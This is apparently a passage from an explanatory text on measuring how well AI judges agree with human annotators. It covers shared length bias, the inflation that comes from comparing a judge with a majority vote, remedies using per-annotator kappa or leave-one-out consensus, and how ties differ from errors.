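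The square-root rule fails when the judge and people share a bias. Suppose people all pick the better answer on 80% of pairs, but on the other 20% they all pick the worse answer because it is longer. Human–human agreement is then 100%. A judge with the same bias also agrees with them 100% of the time, while a judge that is always right agrees only 80%. Choosing the judge by its agreement with people would select the biased one. Adding annotators with the same bias would not help, but labels from an independent source, such as a checked answer or a test that runs the code, would.

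The pooling problem from the vision studies also arises here, when a study compares the judge with a majority vote but compares people with each other. In the example above, a majority of three people is right 89.6% of the time. A judge as accurate as one person would agree with that majority on 74% of items, while two people would agree with each other on 68%. The judge would seem better than a human annotator only because the majority vote is more accurate than one person.

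Two remedies from the vision studies also work here. One is to compute κ between the judge and each person separately. The other is to compare both the judge and each person with the consensus of the other annotators, which requires at least four annotators to avoid a tied vote.

An average over all items can still mix two kinds of disagreement. A tie is a reasonable verdict when people can't tell which answer is better, but an error when they all see the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that stricter instructions to ignore citations could make AI judges call ties on pairs with clear differences, even though the judges still got at least 93% of pairs right when one answer was simply wrong. They could see this only because they had sorted the pairs by what people agreed on before testing the judges.
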